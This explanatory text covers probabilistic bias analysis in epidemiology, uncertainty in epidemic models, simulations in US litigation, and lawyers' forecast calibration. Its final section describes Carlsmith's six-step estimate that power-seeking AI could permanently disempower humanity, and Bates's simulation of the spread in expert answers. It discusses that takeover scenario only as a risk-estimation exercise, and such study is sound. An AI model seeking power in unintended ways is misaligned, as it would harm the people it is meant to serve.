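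Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people with a disease (the cases) and 1,000 people without it (the controls) whether they ever used a certain pesticide, and 300 cases and 200 controls say yes. The odds of exposure are 300/700 among cases and 200/800 among controls, so the odds ratio is 1.71, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of 1.40 to 2.11.

One analyst thinks that cases and controls remember equally well, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true number of exposed cases is then (300 − 50)/0.75, or 333. The number of exposed controls stays at 200, because the 40 non-users who wrongly said yes balance the 40 users who forgot. The corrected odds ratio is 2.0.

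A second analyst thinks that people who have fallen ill search their memories for a cause, and therefore assumes that unexposed cases wrongly report exposure twice as often as unexposed controls. Specificity among cases is then 90%, which gives (300 − 100)/0.70, or 286, exposed cases and a corrected odds ratio of 1.6.

Both analysts now replace their fixed values with triangular distributions, from 70% to 90% for sensitivity and from 3% to 7% for the false-report rate among controls. In each trial, the first analyst uses the controls' false-report rate for cases too, and the second uses double that rate for cases. To include random error, Columbia Public Health's method also shifts each corrected result by a random amount based on the original study's standard error.

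| | Exposed cases | Exposed controls | Odds ratio | 95% interval, bias only | 95% interval, bias and random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 300 | 200 | 1.71 | none | 1.4 to 2.1 (random error only) |
| First analyst | 333 | 200 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Second analyst | 286 | 200 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.0 |

After 10,000 draws of the bias parameters, rerunning either simulation with a new random seed would typically change its median by only about 0.001, yet the two bias-only intervals do not overlap. A larger study would not resolve this disagreement either. With a hundred times as many participants and the same proportions, the conventional interval would narrow to between 1.68 and 1.75, which excludes both corrected estimates.

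The study's own data can't show which analyst is right, because bias parameters "cannot be estimated from the observed data" (*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software). The data can only rule out some values. For example, if sensitivity were 80% and specificity 75%, the formula would give −91 exposed controls. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, advise analysts to find out why a draw produces such a result before discarding it, since the distributions may be poor or the data may have an unrecognised problem.

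A validation study would help by comparing people's answers with a better source, such as purchase records. Among 200 cases who never used the pesticide, the first analyst expects about 10 false reports and the second about 20. Lash and colleagues recommend spending a substantial part of a study's budget on such checks, even if the main study can then include fewer people. They add that validation data can be biased too, because people who agree to extra questions may differ from those who refuse.

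Dependence between the inputs has a different effect here than in the loss-of-control model. If the first analyst drew separate values for cases and controls, the bias-only interval would widen from 1.9–2.1 to about 1.6–2.6. An odds ratio compares two groups, so an error that affects both largely cancels. Treating it as two unrelated errors exaggerates the uncertainty. Lash and colleagues expect sensitivity among cases and controls to be highly correlated when both groups answer the same questionnaire. They warn that ignoring this correlation can make the corrected results more misleading than the original confidence interval.

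### Other biases and the order of correction

The same simulation works for selection bias and confounding with different formulas. Brown and colleagues give the example of a study of lithium use in pregnancy and heart malformations in newborns, which found a risk ratio of 1.65. The study included only live births, so terminated pregnancies could have distorted the comparison. Suppose that 35% of exposed and 30% of unexposed pregnancies with malformations ended in termination, compared with 25% and 20% of those without. The share of pregnancies that remained in each group then gives:

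corrected ratio = 1.65 × (0.70 × 0.75)/(0.65 × 0.80) ≈ 1.67

The corrected ratio was at most 1.80 across the termination rates the researchers tried, so this bias could not explain the association unless the true rates were very different from those.

A study may have all three biases at once. Lash and colleagues recommend correcting them in the reverse of the order they arose, which often means misclassification first, then selection, then confounding. But *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* cautions that the final estimate can depend on the chosen order, which is a problem when nobody knows the right one. It uses a method that corrects the biases simultaneously. It also warns that analysing biases one at a time can mislead, because this assumes that each acts in isolation.

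### Where the distributions come from

Brown and colleagues describe an analysis that used validation data. A study of insurance claims had found almost no association between antidepressants in pregnancy and heart defects in babies, with a risk ratio of 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15). Researchers checked a sample of the recorded defects against full medical records, used the results to set triangular distributions for sensitivity and specificity, and drew 1,000 values. The corrected ratio was 1.06 (0.92 to 1.22). Checking recorded defects shows how many were false positives but not how many real defects were missing from the claims, so the researchers still had to use some judgment to set the sensitivity.

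Many published analyses report less about their inputs. *Evaluation of quantitative bias analysis in epidemiological research* (Akbaş and Hark, 2024) reviewed 91 articles published between 2010 and mid-2023, of which 60 used the probabilistic method.

| Source of the bias parameters | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from outside the study | 26 | 29% |
| Validation data from within the study | 19 | 21% |
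| Educated guess, data constraints or hypothetical data | 4 | 4% |
| Not stated | 42 | 46% |

At most about half of these articles justified their choices with validation data. The true share is probably lower, because some may have named a source without explaining why it fits. For example, a validation study of Danish nurses might be a poor guide to how well American farmers remember a pesticide. Openly stated guesses are rare, but some of the 42 articles that gave no source may also have relied on guesses.

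*A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis applied to epidemiological research* (Petersen, Ranker and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and larger review, found a similar pattern. It covered 238 studies from 2006 to 2019, of which 57% used the probabilistic method. When the source of the bias parameters was specified, it was the literature in 48% of cases and internal validation in 29%. Most studies did not consider several biases together or correlations between errors.

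The corrections also had little influence on conclusions. In 60% of the analyses, the estimate moved by more than 10%, but 63% of investigators kept their original interpretation. Some may have been right to, since moving an odds ratio from 3.0 to 3.4 seldom changes what anyone should do. But Lash and colleagues suggest that investigators have little incentive to take a bias analysis seriously unless journal editors and reviewers insist, because it nearly always widens the interval and casts doubt on the investigators' inference.

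Reporting was poor in drug research too. Hunnicutt, Ulbricht and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic bias analysis in pharmacoepidemiology and comparative effectiveness research*, found only 15 eligible studies published between 2010 and October 2015. Nine simulated an unmeasured confounder, and most of those did not give the range of plausible values for it. The six that simulated misclassification were generally clearer. Most of the 15 did not discuss the shape of the distributions, the number of iterations, sensitivity analyses or diagnostic checks. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a simulation converged or whether its inputs were reasonable.

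Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, found 57 methods that need only a study's published results, so a shortage of methods is not the main obstacle to bias analysis. Three were probabilistic, and 36 used a single fixed value for each bias parameter. The review covered only articles that proposed methods, so it doesn't show how often users justified their inputs. It did find that these articles don't always spell out a method's assumptions, which makes misuse easier.

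Quantitative bias analysis is still rarely used in some fields where bias is an obvious concern. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* reviewed 180 trials that compared treated patients with people from outside the trial. Only two included a quantitative bias analysis, and one of those gave the source of its bias parameters.

### Asking experts about bias

Some analysts elicit the distributions directly. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes a procedure for cases where empirical evidence is lacking. Assessors first work through a checklist of possible flaws in a study, then mark on a scale the range in which they think each bias lies.

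*Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* applied this method in analysing whether to stockpile antiviral drugs for an influenza pandemic. Five reviewers with experience of observational research independently filled in a questionnaire about bias in a study of hospital patients. The analysts took the medians of the reviewers' average biases and of their standard errors, and used these to "correct" the evidence. The medians are easy to calculate but don't reflect disagreement among the reviewers. If all five were equally confident but gave very different answers, the median standard error would be as small as if they had agreed.

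Lash and colleagues doubt that direct elicitation gives accurate bias parameters, because experts read selectively, may prefer a certain answer, overrate studies that agree with them and tend to be overconfident. They advise analysts to inspect the literature themselves, but caution that published studies are also a biased sample and often omit problems with the research.

The shape of the distribution also requires judgment. Lash and colleagues call the uniform distribution "exceptionally unrealistic", because it can make a sensitivity of 0.599 impossible and one of 0.601 as likely as 0.8. The smoother normal and logistic distributions look much alike, but switching from normal to logistic triples the probability that the true value is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

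### When bias analysis goes wrong

A badly done bias analysis can make a weak finding look well tested. In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) criticized three published examples, one each for confounding, misclassification and selection bias. The common faults were the lack of a clear bias model, a worked calculation and computer code; poorly chosen values for the bias parameters; and little effort to explore how uncertain the bias was. They accused no one of bad faith but noted that unfamiliarity with the technique leaves room for deliberate manipulation as well as honest mistakes.

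Lash, Ahern and colleagues propose closer attention to good practice as the remedy. The 2014 guidelines recommend that analysts publish their code, work through one calculation that readers can follow, and explain the values they chose and the reasonable alternatives they rejected. Analysts should then vary the centre and width of each distribution to see how much the result changes. Brown and colleagues add that researchers should specify the bias analysis in the study protocol. Otherwise, the second analyst in the pesticide example might double the false-report rate after seeing that the first correction gave an unwelcome 2.0.

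In *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis*, a commentary on the three examples, Greenland (2021) argues that following the guidelines does not make the resulting interval a valid measure of uncertainty. No analysis can account for every source of error, so he regards such intervals as "only example analyses" that follow from often questionable assumptions. On this view, the pesticide study has no single corrected interval, and an honest report would give both analysts' results, each with the assumption behind it.

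### Is a guess better than no correction?

Defenders of bias analysis reply that leaving it out also requires an assumption. An epidemiologist who reports the uncorrected 1.71 as the pesticide's effect assumes either that sensitivity and specificity are 100% or that the errors cancel. Hardly anyone would defend perfect memory as a best estimate, so a rough range based on some evidence should usually be more realistic.

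The best case for probabilistic bias analysis may be research on power lines and childhood leukaemia, which Lash and colleagues describe. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had found a weak association, with relative risks around 1.7. Pooling them gave an interval of about 1.3 to 2.3 and a *p*-value of 0.0001, and some groups called for expensive measures such as moving power lines. A probabilistic bias analysis produced an interval that included no effect, as well as very large effects that didn't fit records of how common leukaemia was. This was a good reason not to spend heavily based on the pooled result, although it remained unclear whether power lines cause leukaemia.

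Bias analysis can also strengthen a finding. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues examined the claim that a genetic factor explained the association between smoking and lung cancer. Using a bound that required no distributions, they showed that any such factor would need associations at least as strong as the one it was supposed to explain, which was implausible given what was then known.

*Bias analyses*, a set of online notes, quotes an objection to sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding from the supplement to a 2020 study of mammography in women over 70. The supplement calls such analysis "by definition, uninformative" when the amount of confounding is unknown, since it can only conclude that a lot of confounding would cause a lot of bias. It says the situation is different when investigators have some information about the confounder.

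That objection goes too far, because it is useful to know how much confounding would overturn a result. Brown and colleagues discuss a study in which people taking proton pump inhibitors, a type of stomach medicine, had a 38% higher death rate than people taking an alternative. For a single unmeasured confounder to explain this away completely, its association with either the medicine or death would have to exceed a risk ratio of:

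1.38 + √(1.38 × 0.38) ≈ 2.10

Frailty is associated with death at risk ratios above 2, so it remained a possible explanation. If the required risk ratio had been 20, frailty would have been a very poor explanation.

But the defenders' argument does not show that a corrected estimate is always closer to the truth. Assuming no bias is almost certainly wrong, but a specific guess about bias can produce a larger error. If the second analyst is right and the true odds ratio is 1.6, the uncorrected 1.71 is closer than the first analyst's 2.0.

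Critics can at least dispute the guesses in a bias analysis. Lash (2007), in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, re-examined the association between the weedkiller glyphosate and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, without access to the individual records. The original hazard ratio was 2.6, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.4. After correcting for confounding and misclassified exposure, Lash obtained a median of 1.5 and an interval of 0.4 to 8.9. A reader who thinks the correction is too strong can replace one of its distributions and rerun the analysis, but cannot do the same with a statement that "residual confounding may remain". Health technology assessment agencies in the United Kingdom and Canada now recommend quantitative bias analysis when companies submit non-randomised evidence, according to *Current Trends in Quantitative Bias Analysis for Unmeasured Confounders*.

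### How input errors grow in an epidemic model

Epidemic models also depend on quantities that nobody knows well at first, such as how long people are infected before they can infect others. CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, helped guide the British government's response to COVID-19 in March and April 2020. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined how uncertainty in the model's 940 input parameters affected its predictions.

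They found that the output was most sensitive to just 19 of the parameters, and the model magnified uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. In the three-item project, by contrast, independent errors partly cancelled, so the total had a lower relative uncertainty than any one item.

The difference comes from the way infections multiply. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. One case leads to 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, new infections in the tenth round of transmission. If the true figure is 2.75, only 10% higher, the tenth round has about 24,700 new infections, or 2.6 times as many, because every round repeats the same error. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so how much the error grows depends on the stage of the epidemic and what is being predicted.

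Edeling and colleagues also compared the predictions with observed data. The model showed substantial bias and described the data poorly, even when they included the uncertainty in its parameters. They concluded that analysts must also examine the model's structure and the scenarios it assumes, such as when a government imposes restrictions and how far people comply.

Scenarios make such models particularly hard to test. Once a government imposes restrictions, researchers have no outcome to compare with a projection of deaths without them. They can still backtest the model with the actual policies, but that doesn't test a forecast made in advance.

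### Scoring COVID-19 forecasts every week

Short-term forecasts of deaths can be checked against outcomes. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 90 research groups in a common format. Each group gave probabilities for a range of possible death counts in the coming weeks, nationally and by state. The organisers then compared the forecasts with the reported deaths.

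*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 individual models on forecasts made up to October 2021. Most models' 95% intervals contained reported deaths less than 95% of the time, so the models were generally overconfident. About a third of the models were no more accurate than a naive baseline, which essentially assumed that next week's deaths would resemble this week's. A combined forecast from dozens of groups was the most consistently accurate.

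Errors also grew with the forecast horizon, and the score for probabilistic error was three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. A model's accuracy in forecasting next week's deaths is therefore weak evidence that its projection of deaths next year is accurate.

Weekly scoring exposes overconfidence quickly. Suppose a reviewer flags any team whose national 95% intervals miss seven or more times in a year. If the misses are independent, a calibrated team has a 1.5% chance of being flagged, while a team whose intervals cover only 80% of outcomes has a 92% chance. Forecasts for 50 states add less evidence than 50 independent forecasts would, since one unexpected national wave can make most of them miss together.

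Bias analysts get no such feedback. The two analysts of the pesticide study could each publish a hundred corrected intervals and never learn how many contained the true effect. A later randomised trial can sometimes provide a comparison for a medicine, but researchers will not randomly assign people to use a suspected carcinogen.

Analysts' guesses about bias parameters are easier to score than their final intervals. Before researchers check the purchase records in a validation study, analysts could register a 90% range for the rate of false reports among cases, then compare it with the rate found in the records. Repeated over many studies, this would test the inputs the way Cooke's calibration questions test experts, though it would not reveal a confounder that nobody had thought to include.

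## Probabilistic models in litigation

Unlike a bias analyst publishing an interval, an expert witness who presents a simulation in an American court may have to answer questions under oath about the guesses behind it. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look for the weakest guess. Lawyers also use probabilistic models privately to decide what a case is worth and whether to settle. Opposing lawyers seldom get to question these estimates, but most cases end within a few years, so researchers can compare the forecasts with the results.

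### The test for expert evidence

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the expert's method is testable and has passed peer review, what its error rate is, and how widely specialists accept it.

Monte Carlo simulation does well on most of these, but its error rate is easy to misread. After 10,000 trials of the three-item project, the standard error of the mean is 0.25 million, and an expert could truthfully call this the known error of the simulation. But a court deciding whether to rely on the estimate of 330 million needs to know how far estimates made this way have been from final costs.

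Four years later, the Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The judge need not accept a link between them that rests only on the expert's say-so, which lawyers call *ipse dixit*.

The current Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. For the three-item project, random sampling is a reliable method, but the worst case of 150 million also needs sufficient facts or data behind it, and treating the three costs as independent has to be a reliable way to apply the method. Convergence doesn't establish either. In *Burst v. Shell Oil Company et al*, a federal court explained that reliability extends to the facts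 underlying an opinion and to the link between those facts and the conclusion.

Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated that the side offering an expert must show that each requirement for admitting the testimony is more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, which left juries to decide how much a weak input mattered. IADC's *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702*, a guide from an association of defence lawyers, argues that the judge must also keep experts from overstating their conclusions during the trial. The association's members often benefit when judges exclude experts, but overstatement is a real danger with simulations because a witness can easily present a 90% interval as if it covered every source of error.

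In *International Construction Products, LLC v. Caterpillar, Inc.* (2024), a Delaware court applied the amended rule to a forecast of lost profits. It found that projections supplied by the plaintiff's lawyers had no basis except *ipse dixit*, or bare assertion. The case did not involve a simulation, but the same objection would apply to a triangular distribution if a client had supplied its minimum, most likely and maximum values.

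Judgment-based models can still pass the test. Rule 702 allows testimony from experts who rely on experience, who must show that their opinion is reliable but need not show that it is correct. An estimator with 30 years of experience on similar jobs might well persuade a judge to admit the 150 million estimate.

### Simulations that judges have accepted and rejected

Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, found few court opinions on the method but more decisions from the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal within the US Interior Department. The government could reject a bid for an oil and gas lease as below fair market value, and it sometimes estimated that value by simulating the lease's future cash flows. In *Suzanne Walsh* (1983), the board set aside a rejection because the government had referred to a Monte Carlo simulation without explaining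 it. In *Southern Union Exploration* (1987), the board upheld a rejection. According to Poulter, the board generally accepted the results if the government had adequately disclosed and explained its inputs and assumptions. Such disclosure allows a bidder to challenge an assumed oil price but doesn't show that the price is right.

Courts have also accepted that an agency may lack the data for a simulation. In *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA* (1993), an industry group argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have used a simulation to estimate how quickly chloroform breaks down in groundwater. The court appeared to accept the agency's reply that it lacked the necessary data, but it dismissed the argument because nobody had raised it while the agency was writing the rule.

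*Allocating remedial costs at a superfund site using risk magnitude* (2021) describes how experts divided the cost of cleaning up a heavily polluted site among the companies responsible. They combined several lines of evidence in a Monte Carlo analysis to estimate how much waste each company had dumped, then adjusted for how dangerous the chemicals were. The district court applied the basic method, and an appeals court upheld the decision. This use of simulation is relatively tolerant of error because only the companies' shares matter. If the analysts overestimated every company's waste by 20%, each would still pay the same share.

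In the other dispute, the court had to estimate the total cost of a clean-up. The oil company Kerr-McGee had left decades of environmental liabilities with a subsidiary, Tronox, which went bankrupt in 2009. One side's expert used an entirely probabilistic approach and estimated $376 million. Roux Associates, the consultancy that advised the other side, used several methods, including most likely values, and estimated $1.5 to $1.7 billion. By Roux's account, the court rejected the $376 million estimate and used $1.5 billion.

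Poulter also points to *United States v. Shonubi*, a criminal case in which the dispute was over whose data to use. Customs officers had caught Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin, and the trial court found that he had made seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total amount of heroin. A government expert took the amounts that 117 other smugglers had carried, drew seven at random, added them up and repeated this many times. The simulation gave a 99% chance that the seven trips had involved at least 2,090 grams.

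Drawing each trip's load separately assumes that a smuggler who carries little on one trip is no more likely to carry little on the next. Suppose that loads average 400 grams with a standard deviation of 200, and that totals are roughly normally distributed. If trips are independent, there is a 90% chance that seven loads total at least 2,120 grams. If each smuggler carries the same amount on every trip, that minimum falls to about 1,010 grams.

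The trial judge relied partly on the simulation in 1995. The appeals court vacated the sentence in 1997 because it required evidence about what Shonubi himself had carried, which data on other smugglers did not provide.

### Policy choices inside a simulation

Courts also review regulations based on simulated risks. Poulter expected simulation to make the policy choices behind these regulations clearer in some respects and less clear in others.

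Probabilistic modeling can make the degree of caution clearer. Older risk assessments used a single value for each input, and assessors often chose several from the high end to be safe. But if three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of exceeding the chosen value, all three exceed it together once in 8,000 cases. In a New Jersey assessment of chloroform in soil, the single-value method gave a risk of 8.3 in a million, while the 95th percentile of a simulation was 0.95 in a million. A regulator who has the full distribution must choose a percentile openly, and the public can argue about whether the 95th is protective enough.

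Probabilistic models also make some policy choices harder to see. Whether to clean up an old factory site for future homes or only for future workplaces is a policy decision, but a simulation represents it as distributions for who visits the site and for how long. Poulter worried that community groups, unlike industry, often could not afford experts to examine such assumptions. Federal grants to help these groups pay for technical advice were limited to $50,000.

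A simulation can also hide a disagreement between theories. Suppose four experts are evenly split on whether a compass needle points north or south. Poulter remarks that a simulation based on their answers might give east as the answer, which none of them believes. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they don't know whether a chemical causes cancer at every dose or only above a threshold. For setting standards, the National Academy of Sciences recommended analyzing each theory separately and giving the probability that each is correct.

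Judges can recognise some faulty assumptions without statistical training. The EPA once simulated a range of landfills to estimate how much escaping waste would be diluted. A critic, Mark Shere, concluded that the scenarios combined the soil of Phoenix, the rainfall of Seattle and the population density of Newark. The agency had said in 1991 that its model checked for impossible combinations, but Shere found that explanation inadequate. In a 1994 case about selenium, an appeals court rejected an EPA risk estimate that assumed children had daily contact with places such as highway medians.

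### What cross-examination can expose

Rerunning the model of the three-item project would show whether the estimator had added correctly. A lawyer could ask what the last few similar jobs had cost, whether the client suggested the 150 million, how many other ranges the estimator had tried, and why site clean-up was not on the list. The answers could reveal errors in the model's inputs and structure.

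In litigation over the weedkiller paraquat, the plaintiffs' expert, Martin Wells, combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that paraquat nearly triples the risk of Parkinson's disease among exposed workers. He had identified at least 36 studies but used seven. Anyone who entered the same seven studies into the same formula would have got the same result, but the court excluded his testimony. Schachtman Law's *Paraquat Shape-Shifting Expert Witness Quashed*, a defence lawyer's commentary, recounts how his reasons for selecting those studies shifted under the court's scrutiny.

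Much of this questioning happens before trial in depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath. In the litigation over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a US Marine Corps base, the parties had deposed every expert on contamination, causation and damages by August 2026, according to a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

Questioning works only if the other side knows what to ask and can pay for someone to find out. It also won't expose an assumption that both sides share. If the experts for the owner and the builder both forget site clean-up, neither lawyer has a reason to mention it.

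### Where courts misjudge statistics

Courts can reject a flawed estimate and end up with a worse one. After the appeals court's decision, the judge sentenced Shonubi based on the 427.4 grams from his last trip. That figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the total for all eight trips, because it counts the other seven as zero. The law may have good reasons other than accuracy to require specific proof before lengthening a sentence.

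Courts may penalise an agency for admitting uncertainty. In *Gulf South Insulation* (1983), an appeals court overturned a ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The evidence of cancer came from a single animal study, and the estimated risk ranged from zero to 51 in a million. The court objected that a precise estimate requires precise data. It had reason to doubt the study. But Poulter warned that judges might also find a costly regulation unjustified because a simulation shows uncertainty that a single number would not show. If they do, experts have an incentive to report narrower ranges.

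Juries can miss problems in expert testimony that judges later find serious. Stout, a consultancy, describes a case about shipping the household goods of US military personnel. The jury awarded damages based on an expert's regression model, but the judge later concluded that the testimony was unreliable and set the award aside.

Judges may overestimate their own abilities too. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a law review article, cites a finding that nearly 90% of magistrate judges believed that higher courts reversed them less often than most of their peers. The article also notes that lawyers tend to rate themselves above other lawyers at predicting outcomes. At most about half of each group can be right. The finding about judges suggests that they may not notice when they misunderstand statistics, although it doesn't measure their understanding of statistics.

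### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers software that an expert witness relies on, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that someone else presents. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

In August 2025, the Advisory Committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal and redrafted it to cover only AI. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

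The rule is unlikely to take effect soon, if at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. In June, the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the Advisory Committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

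The delay matters little for most simulations, because an expert usually presents them. But the committee's observation that nobody can cross-examine an AI process also applies to a simulation in a spreadsheet, so someone has to be available to explain why the worst case is 150 million.

### Pricing a settlement

Lawyers often value a case with a decision tree, which is an event tree with a gain or loss at the end of each path. Suppose a supplier sues a customer. The supplier's lawyer estimates an 80% chance that the judge will let the case go to trial and a 65% chance of winning there. A win would bring $1 million (70% likely) or $2 million (30%). Preparing the case costs $100,000, and a trial costs another $200,000.

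| Outcome | Probability | Net result | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses the case | 20% | −$100,000 | −$20,000 |
| Supplier loses at trial | 28% | −$300,000 | −$84,000 |
| Supplier wins $1 million | 36.4% | $700,000 | $254,800 |
| Supplier wins $2 million | 15.6% | $1,700,000 | $265,200 |
| Total | 100% | | $416,000 |

Continuing the case is worth $416,000 on average, so a settlement offer of $350,000 looks too low. The supplier might still accept it, because the tree also gives a 48% chance that continuing would lose money.

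If the chance of winning at trial is 52% instead of 65%, the case is worth only $280,800, and the same offer is a good one.

Accountants and lawyers face a similar task when they judge whether a company with unresolved lawsuits is solvent. *Valuing Contingent or Disputed Assets and Liabilities in Solvency Opinions* (Ratner, Edwards et al., 2014) lists multiplying a claim by its probability among the available methods and describes Monte Carlo simulation as a more novel option, but both methods need someone to supply the probability.

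### How well lawyers predict their own cases

The 65% and 52% in the example come from a study of real forecasts. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal and estimated the probability of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers interviewed 481 of the lawyers, from 44 states. On average, the lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance, and 57% had reached their goals.

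| Lawyer for | Lawyers | Average estimate | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |

Only the gap for civil plaintiffs' lawyers is clearly too large to be due to chance. The other three are within about one standard error of zero.

The errors are larger at both ends of the scale than in the overall averages. The 65 lawyers with the lowest estimates gave themselves a 27% chance on average, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers whose estimates were above 65% were overconfident, and their overconfidence tended to grow with their estimates. Among highly confident civil lawyers, the average estimate was 81% and the success rate was 63%. Random error in the estimates would produce some of this pattern, because the highest estimates will include many cases that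 lawyers happened to overrate. Whatever the cause, clients have reason to discount an estimate of 80%.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving an estimate, but their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as that of the lawyers who did not list reasons.

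Lawyers may fail to learn because they misremember their goals. When asked about their results without being reminded of the original goal, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved it, but only 57% had. A lawyer who predicts success 64% of the time and remembers succeeding 66% of the time sees no reason to change their predictions.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of courtroom forecasts. The researchers dropped 331 cases because the trial date moved beyond the end of the study. Of the remaining cases, 59% settled and only 31% went to trial, so many forecasts concerned agreements that the lawyers helped negotiate. The lawyers also chose their own cases and goals.

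Earlier research reviewed by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also found overconfidence among American defence lawyers. In a Dutch study, more confident criminal lawyers won more often, so their estimates had some predictive value. But all this work tested lawyers' direct estimates, not decision trees or simulations. A tree might help by making a lawyer think about each step separately. It could also compound a consistent bias, since a lawyer who overstates each of three probabilities by a tenth overstates their product by about a third.

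A law firm could check whether its lawyers' estimates are accurate by writing down each one, and the goal for the case, before the case ends. If lawyers gave each of 100 unrelated cases an 80% chance of success and won only 63, the firm could be almost certain that they were overconfident.

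## How AI risk models have been built and tested

Researchers who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no known outcomes to score their estimates against, whereas a law firm can score its lawyers' estimates once their cases end. Some of the researchers' models consist entirely of judgments, while others connect judgments to something measurable, such as an AI system's score on a hacking test.

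### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand strategy, at an affordable cost | 65% |
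| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

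Unlike the one in the loss-of-control preprint, this calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however the steps are related, provided that each figure takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then alignment has turned out to be difficult and safeguards have failed, so the fifth step should look more likely than it does today. Small adjustments of this kind add up, and raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points increases the product from 5% to 12%.

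Ten reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The shared structure helped them find where they disagreed but did little to bring their totals closer together.

Researchers can test the early steps long before 2070 by seeing whether developers build such systems, but the last two steps have no track record.

### When the average risk differs from the typical risk

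Carlsmith used a single probability for each step. In 2022, Alex Bates instead simulated the spread of people's answers and reported a typical risk of about 1.6%, much lower than the figures people usually quote.

As a simplified example, suppose that half the experts give each of six steps a probability of 90% and the other half give it 20%. The average for each step is 55%, and multiplying the six averages gives 2.8%. A simulation that picks an answer for each step at random has 64 equally likely combinations.

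| Steps with the high answer | Combinations | Risk | Contribution to the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 6 | 12% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.6% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.58% | 0.18 |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | 0.13% or less | 0.03 |

The median risk is 0.58%, about a fifth of the mean. Seven of the 64 combinations account for 70% of the mean, because a product is large only when nearly all its factors are large.

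The mean is still 2.8% after the simulation. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should normally use the mean, since a 53% risk in one world out of 64 matters however safe the others are. The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life. In that problem, the same unknown probabilities apply to billions of planets, so their spread changes the chance that the galaxy is empty. An AI catastrophe can happen only once, so its probability depends only on the mean.

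The spread is still useful for setting research priorities. Bates concluded that researchers should look for the questions that best separate high-risk worlds from low-risk ones, such as whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources.

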